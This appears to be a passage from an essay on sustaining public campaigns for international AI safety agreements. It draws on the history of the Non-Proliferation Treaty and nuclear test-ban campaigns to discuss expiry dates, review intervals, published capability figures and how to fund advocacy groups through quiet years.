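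The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better, because it provided for review conferences and required its members to decide after 25 years in force whether to extend it. The conferences have met about every five years since 1975, but regular meetings alone did not make the nuclear powers give way. Those of 1980 and 1990 ended without an agreed final statement, largely because of disputes over nuclear testing. When the extension decision came due in 1995, the nuclear powers badly wanted to make the treaty permanent. They got a permanent extension along with a commitment to finish negotiating a comprehensive test ban by the following year, and governments signed that ban in September 1996.

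This suggests campaigners should ask for an expiry date as well as a review date. A government can complete a review and change nothing, but it has to bargain if it wants to keep an agreement that is about to lapse. The risk is that the agreement lapses and the public loses whatever protection it gave.

AI agreements would also need much shorter intervals between reviews. If capability doubled every six months, as in the earlier hypothetical, models would become about a thousand times as capable in the five years between reviews (2^10 = 1,024). With a review every six months, they would only double between reviews, but officials could hardly renegotiate a treaty that often. A compromise would be to review the technical limits twice a year and the whole agreement every two years.

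### Measuring what the agreement leaves out

The St. Louis tooth survey had produced vivid figures for fallout. After 1963 campaigners had nothing as vivid for underground tests or for the growing number of warheads on each missile. AI campaigners could prepare such figures before governments sign an agreement. Under the hypothetical agreement on hospital attacks, they would report both the falling number of hospitals that had to turn patients away and the rising length of the tasks that internal models could complete, because either figure alone would mislead people.

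Harris and colleagues provide modest support for this approach, since the article about existing cages increased opposition to animal farming while the one about reforms had no clear effect. Regular figures would also partly answer Leicht's objection that AI safety has nothing like a count of road deaths, but they would measure capability rather than danger. Companies hold most of the data, so campaigners would probably have to get the agreement to require publication.

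Publishing figures alone will not keep a movement going. The Swedish station at Hagfors published its records of underground tests while the movement was quiet, but few people marched because of them. Such work may matter more later, by educating the people who lead the next campaign, as the Stockholm institute's papers educated Forsberg.

### Paying for the quiet years

Organizations that survived the 1970s helped the Freeze grow quickly, and Harrison likewise advises protest groups to have organizations ready before a shocking event brings the public to them. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, makes a case for patient funding. It analyzed ten major national policy changes in the United States and found that they took, on average, at least 40 smaller victories over 25 to 30 years. It studied only successes, so its figures don't measure how often patient funding fails. Many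 AI campaigners also doubt that they have 25 years.

The death penalty study suggests that if donations rise after a partial victory and later fall, the months after an agreement are the time to build a reserve, although spending on a larger office will also seem most justified then. In the earlier example of a test ban organization with 100 supporters, two years of surpluses before the ban would have totaled $800, enough to cover the later shortfall of $150 a year for more than five years.

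Large donors could cover such shortfalls more easily, but their money exposes a group to political attack. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior officials in the Trump administration were tracking who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice they could link to major donors. Members' dues are harder to attack, but they fall when public interest does. A group that saves dues while it is popular would depend less on large donors and new dues later.
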